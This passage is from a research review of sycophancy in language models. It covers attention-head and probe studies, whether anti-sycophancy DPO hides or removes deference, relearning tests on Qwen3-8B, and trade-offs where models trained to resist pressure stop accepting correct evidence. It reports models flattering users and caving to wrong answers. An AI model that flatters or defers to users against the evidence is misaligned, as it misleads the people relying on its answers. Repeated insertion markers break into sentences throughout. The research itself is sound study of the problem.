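| Sycophancy after anti-sycophancy DPO | 2% | 28% |
| Probe AUROC before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe AUROC after anti-sycophancy DPO | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe AUROC after the shuffled control | 0.843 | 0.676 |

All the changes in AUROC fall within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance for treating scores as equivalent. Anti-sycophancy training therefore barely changed this signal, though it greatly reduced the behaviour.

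This is a careful experiment, but it can't show that the sycophancy was masked rather than removed. The training data reward the model for correcting users who are wrong and agreeing with users who are right, so the heads would have to keep carrying the user's opinion even if the model no longer deferred to it.

Pandey also removed the direction that separates false statements from true ones, which reduced sycophancy in Mistral by 14% before the DPO training and 22% after it. That result doesn't fit neatly with this reading. If the direction's only effect were to flag errors, removing it should have increased sycophancy. The direction may have several effects, or removing it may disturb something else.

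Pandey's results also apply mainly to factual claims. On contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads ranked highly, but the direction they wrote was nearly at right angles to the one for factual errors. Silencing them changed agreement only slightly, and whether agreement rose or fell depended on the model.

### Following the opinion from the prompt to the answer

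*When Truth Is Overridden* was an early attempt to trace how a user's opinion affects the answer. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to show which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, a preference between the correct answer and the user's wrong one emerged around layers 16 to 19. The model came to favour the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion, but shifted toward the user's answer when it contained one.

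When the prompt contained an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer. The opinion seems to have prevented that preference from forming, which differs slightly from the study's description of later layers overriding learned knowledge. In a test of causation, copying activations from prompts without an opinion into prompts with one reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. The reverse swap made the model sycophantic on 47% of prompts that contained no opinion. But these swaps were at layer 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so they reveal little about where the opinion first affected the computation.

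Pandey's measurements suggest that a late override may also be less distinct in larger models. In Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, the difference between honest and sycophantic runs peaked before the last layer and then shrank, as we would expect if later layers worked against an earlier judgement. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a reversal.

The logit lens can also miss an opinion that the model has encoded but not yet turned into an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing two ways of changing a model's answer from, say, D to B. In one, the user says that the answer is B. In the other, the user gives no opinion, and the researchers swap the labels so that the correct option is called B. Heads that matter in both cases help retrieve the answer, while those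 that matter only when the user gives an opinion probably carry that opinion.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the activations at the end of the prompt around layer 12, before answer retrieval began at layer 17. A small set of early heads carried the opinion, and a probe could recover the user's answer from their outputs but not the correct answer. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and left accuracy nearly unchanged on prompts without an opinion. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

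Silencing heads made sycophancy worse in Pandey's study of Gemma-2-2B, but this doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and colleagues' result, because the two studies chose their heads differently. Chen and colleagues looked for heads that carry what the user said, so disabling them should reduce deference. Pandey looked for heads that respond to whether the user's statement is false, and disabling those should increase deference. A head could also do both to some degree, which might help explain why Pandey's intervention had the opposite effect in Qwen.

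The opinion heads are therefore a better place to look for masked sycophancy. In Llama, eight of the ten most important heads were the same for multiple-choice and free-form answers, so they don't simply copy an answer letter. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads suppressed the model's original answer.

### Reader and writer heads

In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), Gupta and colleagues traced a similar route for several types of cue. They collected questions on which a cue switched a model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one the cue suggested, a change they call caving. They found the small circuit described earlier by resetting the heads in a band of middle layers one at a time and counting how many answers became correct again.

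The important heads fall into two groups, readers and writers, according to where each one's attention is strongest. A reader attends most often to the letter of the cued option. A writer attends mostly to other text, but resetting the head corrects many answers. The names suggest that readers pick up the cued letter and writers pass it on to the answer.

The evidence that the heads have these separate roles is weaker than the evidence for the circuit as a whole. A head may attend to a letter because the model is about to choose it. In prompts with no cue, the readers attended most to a particular wrong letter in 22–47% of the cases where the model chose that letter, compared with 4% of the cases where it answered correctly. Several readers also had almost no effect when reset individually.

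Gupta and colleagues tested the path from reader heads to writer heads only in Gemma-2-2B. Resetting three early readers corrected 17 of 76 answers, but only 1 when the researchers also held the writers at their values from the prompt with the cue. Resetting three random heads from the same layers corrected 10 answers, but only 3 with the writers held. The writers therefore seem to be influenced by many heads, including some that aren't readers.

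To test whether post-training had built cue-following into these heads, the researchers restored the base model's query and output weights in three readers and three writers in Tulu-3-8B, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B. Query weights affect where a head attends, and output weights affect what it adds to the residual stream. The assistant caved on 80% of the test prompts before the change and 81–82% after it. The heads still received input from layers that post-training had changed, so this shows only that these particular weights don't account for the caving.

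### Did pretraining or alignment tuning create the susceptibility?

Three months earlier, most of the same researchers had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that alignment tuning largely shapes a model's susceptibility to cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their assistant versions on seven types of cue. Four of the base models switched to the cued answer on at most 4% as many questions as their assistant versions did. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B switched on 11 questions, and the assistant version on 5,953. In OLMo-2-7B, the switching rate rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training that teaches a model to imitate example responses.

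The October study attributes much of this gap to the format of the prompts. A chat prompt contains special markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and most base models handle this format badly. Four of the six base models answered only 11–16% of questions correctly in chat format without a cue. A model that mostly answers with the same letter regardless of the question will sometimes be right by luck, and a cue will then rarely change its answer, which would look like resistance to cues.

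The researchers therefore tested each base model and its assistant version in both formats. The table gives the percentage of answers that a cue changed, counting only questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue.

| | Plain text, base | Plain text, assistant | Chat, base | Chat, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
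| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, post-training appears to create the tendency to follow cues in Gemma, Llama and OLMo. In plain text, every base model already follows cues fairly often, and post-training significantly reduces this in four of the six. It increases it in OLMo-2, but that increase is no longer significant when the researchers score the generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters. Some of the chat comparisons rest on only 31 to 51 questions because the base models answered so few correctly.

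Qwen-2.5-7B is a useful check on this explanation. In Gupta and colleagues' July study, it was the outlier whose base version followed cues more often than its assistant version. It is also one of the few base models that can answer questions in chat format. Gupta and colleagues noted that earlier Qwen assistants had helped to filter its pretraining data and generate some of it, which might be how the base model learned to handle that format.

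The July study also found that the base models' activations contained little information about whether a cue would succeed, beyond what was in the question. That test used the same prompts, so it has the same weakness. Even so, the activations contained a clear signal for one cue, a user's suggested answer. That signal raised the AUROC by 0.17 on average across four base models, compared with 0.03 for the other cues.

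Both studies can be right, because pretraining seems to supply the heads and post-training leads the model to use them in conversation. Post-training still matters a great deal for deployed assistants, since people talk to them in chat format. But there may be no particular set of sycophantic training examples whose influence decorrelation could reverse.

### How little training brings the heads into use

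After only 50 training steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples, the Llama-3.1-8B base model gave the cued answer on 86–94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Even training on 200 examples about computer code raised the rate to 81–91%.

These percentages are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which another assistant had given in to the user. On questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, the short training and the full fine-tuning made the model about equally susceptible. Resetting the eight heads found in Meta's own assistant corrected 54–73% of the changed answers after training on the ordinary examples, and 37–58% after training on code. Resetting random sets of eight heads corrected at most 4%. The short training therefore made the model use much of the same circuit.

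Putting a conversation in the prompt had some of this effect without any training. When Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary exchanges before the question as chat turns, cues changed 19 of the base model's 41 correct answers, but cues changed none when the same text was written as plain questions and answers. The 41 answers come from only 11 questions, though a weaker version of the pattern also appeared in Gemma-2-2B.

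In the October study, later stages of post-training strengthened the effect of cues. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, the cue's effect on the probability of the wrong option grew in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. With mildly worded user opinions, the increase was about 7 percentage points in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. With one standard set of suggested answers, it was only 0.9 points in Tulu-3-8B, which could be chance. The 70B version of Tulu-3 showed no change, but reinforcement learning had barely altered its weights.

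This increase is surprising because checkable rewards don't depend on whether people like being agreed with. To see what had changed, Gupta and colleagues replaced each model's attention patterns in six middle layers with those of its counterpart from the other stage. This moved the effect of suggested answers 61–73% of the way to the counterpart's level. In Tulu, swapping some of the first randomly chosen sets of layers worked about as well, apparently because they included the layer with the main writer, but later random sets that avoided the circuit had little effect. So the last stage seems to have changed how strongly the model uses an existing route.

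The training recipe can matter more than any single stage. Meta's assistant and Tulu-3-8B start from the same base model, but cues raised the probability of a wrong option by about 15 points less in Meta's assistant than in the final version of Tulu.

The DPO stage can also increase sycophancy without an obvious cause in the data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examines OLMo 3, which became much more sycophantic during DPO. A language model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, and the sycophantic response was more often the rejected one. Removing 30,000 pairs flagged by a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. These results would be consistent with general training engaging a mechanism from pretraining, although the judge and the probe could both have missed a subtler signal.

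Other work also suggests that fine-tuning tends to reuse or work around what the model learned in pretraining. In the 2024 study of toxicity in GPT-2 described earlier, Andrew Lee and colleagues found that DPO bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

### Components other than attention heads

Attention heads may be only part of the mechanism. Each layer also contains an MLP, a block that transforms the activations at each token separately. Noël reports in *Belief Without Justification* that one weight matrix in a single MLP mediates sycophancy in ten of eleven open models. Weakening the main component of that matrix lowered sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it made models more sycophantic on neutral prompts. The method failed in Mistral-7B, apparently because the influence was spread more widely.

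This doesn't necessarily conflict with the work on heads, since a head could carry the opinion to an MLP that then uses it. But intact heads then wouldn't prove that the whole pathway still works. The location may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) distinguishes three modes and finds that only one depends on clearly identifiable heads, though all three have separable representations in the residual stream.

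Removing all of these components could also remove useful behavior. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found twenty MLP neurons in the small model Qwen3.5-2B that control whether it reconsiders an answer. When these were disabled, the rate at which the model gave in to repeated pressure on 30 questions fell from 36.7% to zero, but its useful corrections of false statements were also suppressed. Ma and colleagues similarly found that giving in to unsupported objections and updating on real evidence rely on overlapping heads and neurons, though the amount of overlap varies between models and tasks. A component that survives anti-sycophancy training may therefore be one that the model also uses to learn from its user.

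## Whether trained-away sycophancy comes back

A relearning test more directly measures how easily a repaired model would start deferring to users again, which we can't learn from an intact attention head. Researchers fine-tune the repaired model and a model that never had the unwanted behaviour on examples of it, then count the training steps until each model shows it. If the repaired model needs far fewer steps, much of the original tendency was probably still there.

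### What fast and slow relearning can show

The earlier two-number model shows that this test can detect some kinds of hiding and miss others. Suppose the user's opinion shifts the log-odds by $gb$, where $b$ is the strength of the pull toward the opinion and $g$ is a gate that anti-sycophancy training has closed. Gradient descent on sycophantic examples then changes $gb$ at a rate proportional to

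$$g^2 + b^2$$

With $g = 0$ and $b = 2$, this is 4. In a model that never deferred to users, $b$ might be only 0.2, which gives 0.04, so the repaired model would start to relearn a hundred times faster.

Suppose instead that training left the gate open and added a component $c = -2$ that cancels $b = 2$. The opinion's effect is $b + c$, and each training step changes both numbers equally, whatever their values. This model would relearn sycophancy no faster than a model in which both are zero, even though $b$ is still 2. So fast relearning is good evidence that some of the original mechanism survived, but slow relearning doesn't show that it was removed.

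The length of the training matters too. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, fine-tuned it on data that lacked some of the rules, and then retrained it on the original grammar. After shorter fine-tuning, the network relearned most of the suppressed rules much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. After longer fine-tuning, it lost its internal representations of the rules and most of this advantage. The lowest-level rules always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, because training first had to undo their suppression. Longer training might therefore remove a tendency that brief training only hides.

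A relearning test also needs a comparison with a model that never encountered the removed material. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a memorised secret out of a model and found that one to three training steps on the secret brought it back. It concludes that a secret which returns in one step "was not removed". But it compares the edited model with the unedited one, which took two steps. That comparison doesn't show how much of the speed came from surviving memory, because a model that had never encountered the secret might also learn it quickly.

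### Wrappers around old skills

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that fine-tuning usually leaves a model's existing skills in place and adds a small transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count certain letters in a string, mostly "a", then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting the "a"s as before and adding one.

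Models with almost no earlier training at counting "b" did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons from such a model, it could count "a" again. Probes could also still read the number of "a"s from its activations.

They then retrained the fine-tuned models to count "a". Models with plenty of earlier training on counting "b" recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Those with little such training, where the evidence for a wrapper was strongest, needed about 3,000. A comparison model that first learned to count "b" and then trained on "a" needed 4,500, and learned the task only at the higher of two learning rates. The old skill therefore gave the wrapped models a modest head start.

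The wrapper was useful in this experiment because the old count predicted the new answer. In decorrelated data, by contrast, deferring to the user doesn't help a model match the targets. Jain and colleagues also studied models with the counting program built into their weights. Fine-tuning changed where these models attended only when the data lacked the shortcut and the learning rate was high enough. This gives some reason to hope that decorrelation can reach the underlying mechanism, though developers often fine-tune at low learning rates.

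In a test closer to ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short children's stories with features such as plot twists. They used three methods to stop the models from writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist at the higher learning rate.

| Model | Before retraining | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
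|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |
| Filtering | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and randomisation | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and "mix and match" | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |

All three repaired models relearned faster than the control, which had never trained on twists. But two of them were still writing many twists when retraining began, so part of their lead came from incomplete removal. The randomisation model gives the fairest comparison because it started level with the control, at 12%. After 30 iterations it had reached 56%, while the control had reached 31%.

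Writing a twist is a skill, whereas sycophancy is a tendency to agree with people even when they are wrong. Every chat model is able to agree with people, but a model can have that ability without the tendency, so we need relearning tests on sycophancy itself.

### Inducing sycophancy in Qwen3-8B and training it away

*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, a post on a researcher's personal site, describes such a test from 2026. The researcher wrote four kinds of social pressure, such as "My professor said...", for each of 817 factual questions. Qwen3-8B generated 3,236 sycophantic replies, and the researcher fine-tuned the same model on them. The researcher then used DPO on 3,074 pairs to train the resulting model to prefer honest replies to sycophantic ones.

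A larger model judged more than 20,000 responses from each version. The last row of the table gives the average AUROC across layers for probes trained to predict sycophantic replies from the sycophantic model's activations.

| | Original model | After sycophancy training | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall sycophancy score | 0.256 | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Abandoned a correct answer when challenged | 26% | 60% | 26% |
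| Agreed with a suggested wrong answer | 39% | 60% | 45% |
| Gave sycophantic feedback on arguments | 3% | 39% | 4% |
| Probe AUROC | 0.611 | 0.815 | 0.677 |

DPO reversed most of the change in behaviour. To test how easily the sycophancy could return, the researcher fine-tuned the original and repaired models on the same sycophantic data for 50 steps. Every five steps, the researcher measured the sycophancy gap, which is how much worse a model does under pressure than without it. The repaired model's gap was 0.280 after five steps, larger than the original model's gap of 0.255 after all 50.

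The researcher concludes that DPO suppressed the sycophancy and left its internal pathway intact. The tenfold difference in relearning speed is the most direct evidence so far that preference training can hide sycophancy, but the experiment has several confounds.

The most serious problem is that the original model had never seen these data. The relearning examples seem to be the ones that induced the sycophancy, and DPO then used the same replies as examples of what to avoid, so the repaired model may have remembered their wording. *RepSelect* (2026) avoids this problem in its relearning test for sycophancy by using 250 pairs of responses for removal, 250 different pairs for relearning and another 200 to measure the result. If sycophancy returned quickly under that design, memory of particular replies would be a much weaker explanation.

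The two models also started with different rates of sycophancy. After DPO, the repaired model agreed with 45% of suggested wrong answers, compared with 39% for the original. Because the original was also somewhat sycophantic, the test compares a model whose sycophancy rose and fell with one that had an ordinary amount all along.

The measure of relapse may also be unreliable. In a later post, another repaired model had a gap of about 0.26 on a quick measure based on answer probabilities, but only 0.027 in its written responses. The researcher thinks the two measures agree better for DPO, but if the relearning test used the quick measure, a score of 0.280 might overstate how sycophantic the model's replies had become.

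The researcher induced this sycophancy with brief fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts. A tendency that developed throughout a model's training may be harder to suppress or to bring back. The repair also didn't decorrelate user opinion from the labels, since the users in these data seem to have been wrong throughout.

### Fainter traces after other kinds of training

The probe results, which had seemed to independently support the relearning test, changed a great deal later in the series. The researcher repaired the same kind of sycophantic model with several other methods, including GRPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a frozen reference copy. The table shows how well the sycophantic model's probes worked on each repaired model in three rounds of measurement. A dash marks a score missing from the posts.

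| Model | Sycophancy score | AUROC, early posts | AUROC, rerun | AUROC, last run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.256 | 0.611 | – | 0.661 |
| DPO | 0.268 | 0.677 | 0.784 | – |
| SimPO | 0.176 | 0.503 | 0.676 | – |
| GRPO | 0.169 | – | 0.665 | 0.651 |
| DPO with rewritten answers | 0.166 | – | – | 0.701 |

The second post, *DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*, reports that the probe performed at chance on the SimPO-trained model. The researcher suggested that DPO had preserved the sycophancy because its reference copy was the sycophantic model, while SimPO training let the model move away from that starting point. But new probes trained on the SimPO model could still predict its sycophantic replies, so the information had not disappeared.

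The third post, *Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*, undermined that explanation. It tested IPO, a method that uses the same reference copy as DPO but a different loss. The old probe worked even worse on IPO than on SimPO, yet IPO left the sycophancy score at 0.281 and cut accuracy on plain questions from 61.6% to 46.6%. Poor performance by the old probe can therefore mean that training disrupted the model generally and did little to reduce its sycophancy.

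By the fourth post, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, the SimPO score had risen to 0.676. This change of 0.17 between runs is more than twice the original gap of 0.066 between DPO and the untouched model. The post also reports that new probes could barely predict the GRPO model's own sycophantic replies, with a signal above chance in only 7 of 36 layers, compared with 32 in the last run. These numbers are too unstable to rank the methods by how much sycophancy they left behind.

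The last run includes a baseline, the original model, which never went through the sycophancy training. *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy* reports that the old probe scored 0.651 on the GRPO model and 0.661 on the original. By this measure, GRPO left no more trace of sycophancy than the original model had.

DPO improved on its original result when it was given different training pairs. *Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* kept the algorithm and its settings, but used a larger model to rewrite the sycophantic model's answers according to seven written principles. DPO then trained the sycophantic model to prefer the rewrites to its own answers. The sycophancy score fell to 0.166. The rewrites were about 10% longer, and the researcher warns that a preference for length may explain some of the improvement.

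The posts report a relearning test only for the first DPO model. The same test would be well worth running on the SimPO and GRPO models. If they relearned sycophancy as slowly as the original model, that would suggest the quick relapse was specific to the first DPO training and not a general result of anti-sycophancy training.

### When ordinary fine-tuning raises sycophancy anyway

Developers are more likely to fine-tune a repaired model on ordinary instructions than on flattery, so a relapse under ordinary training would matter more in practice. But Gupta and colleagues found that untreated models can also become more sycophantic after such training, so an increase isn't necessarily a relapse. A test for relapse under ordinary training therefore needs a different control, the same model without the repair.

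### When the remedy strengthens the tendency

Training meant to remove sycophancy can also increase it. Africa and Mani made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on only about 20 arithmetic problems, after which the models agreed with users' wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average. When they then applied consistency training to these models, sycophancy usually increased.

The table shows what happened next in models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The control was a model trained on its own most likely answers.

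| Training method | Runs that reduced sycophancy | Average change, points |
|---|---|---|
| Match activations with and without the cue (ACT) | 10% | +18.8 |
| Match outputs with and without the cue (BCT) | 35% | +10.0 |
| Revise a draft answer | 24% | +7.8 |
| Score its own answers | 24% | +6.0 |
| Choose the most confident of three answers | 12% | +4.2 |
| Keep answers that agree across formats | 20% | +4.2 |
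| Choose among differently generated answers | 42% | −1.7 |
| Control | 30% | −0.7 |

Africa and Mani's main explanation is that consistency training teaches a model to match its own answers, which helps only if those answers are good. Irpan and colleagues had used ordinary assistants, whose answers to prompts without a cue were mostly free of sycophancy. If a model is already sycophantic, the answers it is trained to match may be sycophantic too. Africa and Mani also suggest that sycophancy is easy to reinforce because it is so uniform. The sycophantic replies in their data followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while models that exploited flaws in grading did so in many different ways.

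This explanation fits the methods that train on revised or selected answers better than ACT and BCT. In the published example for those two methods, the prompt without a cue only asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21. It includes no answer from the user, so it isn't obvious how the model's reply could teach it to agree with mistaken users.

ACT and BCT may also have produced these results by damaging the models. In one appendix table, models trained with ACT and BCT average 28% and 26% accuracy on MMLU, about what guessing would give, compared with roughly 52% for the other methods. A model that can no longer do the arithmetic can't reliably correct its user. Both methods also match the ends of the two prompts, even though the example prompts end in completely different words, and this might itself disrupt a model. But other averages in the same appendix are inconsistent with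 these accuracy figures, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

For the other methods, choosing or revising answers seems to contribute to the problem, since training on unselected answers (the control) left average sycophancy almost unchanged. The evidence is limited because only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control in a direct comparison.

The starting model made a larger difference. Averaged over those five methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 0.2 points in the assistant version. Africa and Mani infer that earlier preference training protects a model from this increase, and they recommend reducing sycophancy before applying consistency training.

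## Whether the trained model still listens to a user who is right

A model could stop deferring to mistaken users by learning to shift its answers away from users' opinions in general. This would replace one shortcut with another, because the user's opinion would still affect the answer regardless of its merit. In the two-number model, suppose the model's own evidence is $a = 1$ and training changes the pull of the user's opinion from $b = 2$ to $b = -2$. When the user is wrong, the probability of the correct answer rises from 27% to 95%. A model that ignored the user would reach only 73%, so a test with only mistaken users would rank the contrarian model higher. When the user is right, the probability of the correct answer falls from 95% to 27%, and only a test that includes users who are right can detect this.

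A model can also become stubborn without becoming contrarian, ignoring good corrections along with unsupported objections. A test with only mistaken users would miss that too.

### Testing both sides

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that steering a model away from sycophancy can also make it less willing to agree with a user who is right. Buchan took the average difference between Llama-3-8B's activations before disagreeing and before agreeing, and added it to the activations while the model ran. The user took each side of 25 topics in turn. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats are better than dogs, steering cut agreement by 89%. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the moon landing was real, by 14% to 20%, depending on which items are counted. The unsteered model already rejected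 the false versions at least 94% of the time, so a test using only those would have shown no side effect.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) states two separate requirements. Let $Q$ be a question, $C$ the evidence in the prompt, $C'$ different evidence, and $P$ an assertion of authority that adds no evidence. The model's distribution over responses, $\pi$, should satisfy

$$\pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) = \pi(\cdot \mid \varnothing, C, Q) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \pi(\cdot \mid P, C, Q) \neq \pi(\cdot \mid P, C', Q)$$

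A model that ignores everything it is told meets the first condition but fails the second. The second condition is lenient because a response that changes in the wrong direction also meets it. The paper calls a model sycophantic if it fails either condition, which extends the word beyond its usual meaning to include stubbornness. However, its training method usefully rewards the two conditions separately.

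### Less yielding, and often less updating

Ma and colleagues measured unsupported yielding and rational updating in four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model first answers a question with no opinion in the prompt. If the answer is right, the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" The rate of unsupported yielding is the share of these right answers that the model then changes to wrong ones. If the first answer is wrong, the model receives a short note with evidence for the right one, presented either as a reference or as the user's opinion. The rate of rational updating is the share of these wrong answers that the model corrects.

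The questions come from TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (obscure facts), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (algebra problems). Before training, three of the models gave up 50% to 74% of their right answers on average, and Qwen3 gave up 17%. All four corrected 54% to 64% of their wrong answers when given a reference note, and fewer when the same note came from the user.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model with DPO, either only on examples of resisting pressure or also on examples of updating on evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points.

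| Questions | Training examples | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, note from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resisting | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | Resisting | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | Resisting | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | Resisting | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
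| AQuA | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

EX-FEVER shows the problem most clearly. On a separate set of questions from that dataset, the original model gave in to 91% of unsupported objections and accepted 80% of the reference notes that showed it was wrong. If the test questions had similar starting rates, the trained model still gave in to about 58% of unsupported objections but accepted only about 26% of the notes. A test that measured only how often the model gave in to unsupported objections would have shown a large improvement.

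The trade-off isn't inevitable. On PopQA, the same kind of training reduced yielding and increased updating. Across all four models and datasets, training on resistance reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, and some form of updating got worse in nine of those 12. Counting falls of any size slightly overstates how common the problem is. The three-point fall on TruthfulQA, for example, amounts to about two questions. The other four cases were all in Qwen3, which had yielded least to begin with and yielded more after the training.

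Training on both kinds of example improved all three measures in 9 of the 16 cases. On EX-FEVER, it prevented the collapse in updating and kept most of the gain in resistance, so the collapse seems to have come mainly from what the one-sided data left out. But it increased yielding in Llama on AQuA, and in Qwen3 it improved all three measures on only one dataset.

Neither training set is decorrelated in Wei and colleagues' sense, because in both, a user who offers only an opinion is always wrong. The results are therefore better evidence about anti-sycophancy training in general than about balanced opinions.

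### Shared components don't rule out selectivity

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head contributed to yielding under pressure and to updating on evidence. On TruthfulQA, 32 to 45 of the 50 most important neurons for one behaviour were also in the top 50 for the other, depending on the model. For attention heads, the overlap was 26 to 35 of 50. Pressure and evidence also moved the activations in similar directions, with average cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84.

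Some of this similarity probably arises because both directions come from comparing a conversation that has a second user message with one that doesn't, so both include the effect of any second message. Components that help the model choose between two answers would also rank high for both behaviours. Ma and colleagues used random components as their control, but an irrelevant second message would have been a stricter one.

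Removing from each direction the part it shared with the other raised the number of steering settings that improved updating without increasing yielding from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains were small, often one or two questions. Simpler remedies also tend to be indiscriminate. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad added system prompts against sycophancy that mentioned only the user, the models became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources as well as from users. The two declines had a correlation of 0.87 across the frontier models they tested.

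He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, had more success with a method that first asks the model to quote the user's unsupported claims and any relevant information from the prompt. When the model answers, the method lowers its attention to the claims and raises its attention to the information, without changing any weights. In Qwen3.5-9B, the rate of following a user's wrong claim fell from 24.5% to 6.0%, while the rate of following the supplied information rose from 50.5% to 60.2%. Applying the same changes to randomly chosen words made both rates worse.

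When He and colleagues blocked attention to the user's claims completely, the model followed only 1.9% of wrong claims, but its accuracy when users were right fell from 97.3% to 92.9%. This drop understates how much accuracy a model can lose by ignoring users, because the benchmark includes only questions that the model answers correctly on its own, so no user ever corrects a mistake. The supplied information is also deliberately false whenever it conflicts with the model's answer, so a model scores well by following documents over opinions, which isn't quite the same as learning from someone who is right.

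### A hesitant suggestion that happens to be correct

Wei and colleagues never tested whether their trained models would agree with a correct sum. Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on several remedies, including fine-tuning on Wei and colleagues' synthetic data, in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, had the user suggest the correct answer while admitting they were unsure, and counted how often the model accepted it.

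The paper's own method, SMART, has the model explore alternative lines of reasoning, branching more where it is uncertain. Reinforcement learning then rewards both correct final answers and steps that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. The table also includes GRPO, which here rewards only the final answer, and the untrained models prompted to think step by step. The first column gives each model's accuracy when the user's question contains a false claim.

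| Method | Mistral-7B, accuracy despite a false claim, % | Mistral-7B, accepts a correct suggestion, % | Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy despite a false claim, % | Qwen2.5-7B, accepts a correct suggestion, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | 9.3 | 60.9 | 7.5 | 73.3 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic data | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.6 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 31.4 | 35.9 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 42.6 | 64.8 | 50.3 | 79.6 |

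The step-by-step prompt scores well on correct suggestions mostly because those models accept nearly any suggestion. Fine-tuning on the synthetic data modestly improved resistance to wrong suggestions, but the models then rejected more than half of the correct ones. A third model, LLaMA-2-7B, accepted 35% of correct suggestions after this fine-tuning and 72% after SMART. SMART also did better at resisting wrong suggestions, so resisting mistaken users does not require rejecting correct ones.

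This is the closest thing to a direct test of the original method on users who are right. But Beigi and colleagues give no acceptance rate for the models before fine-tuning without the step-by-step prompt, so we don't know how far fine-tuning lowered it. They also describe the synthetic data as teaching models to disagree with incorrect claims. If they left out the examples where the user is right, some of the overcorrection would come from that imbalance.

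### Training on good and bad persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, built the balance into the training data. Two small models debate a trivia question for up to four turns. At each turn, a model writes several replies under different instructions, such as to argue from logic or emotion, or to be resistant or accepting, and the debate branches from each one. A reply $y$ then gets the score

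$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y'} s(y')$$

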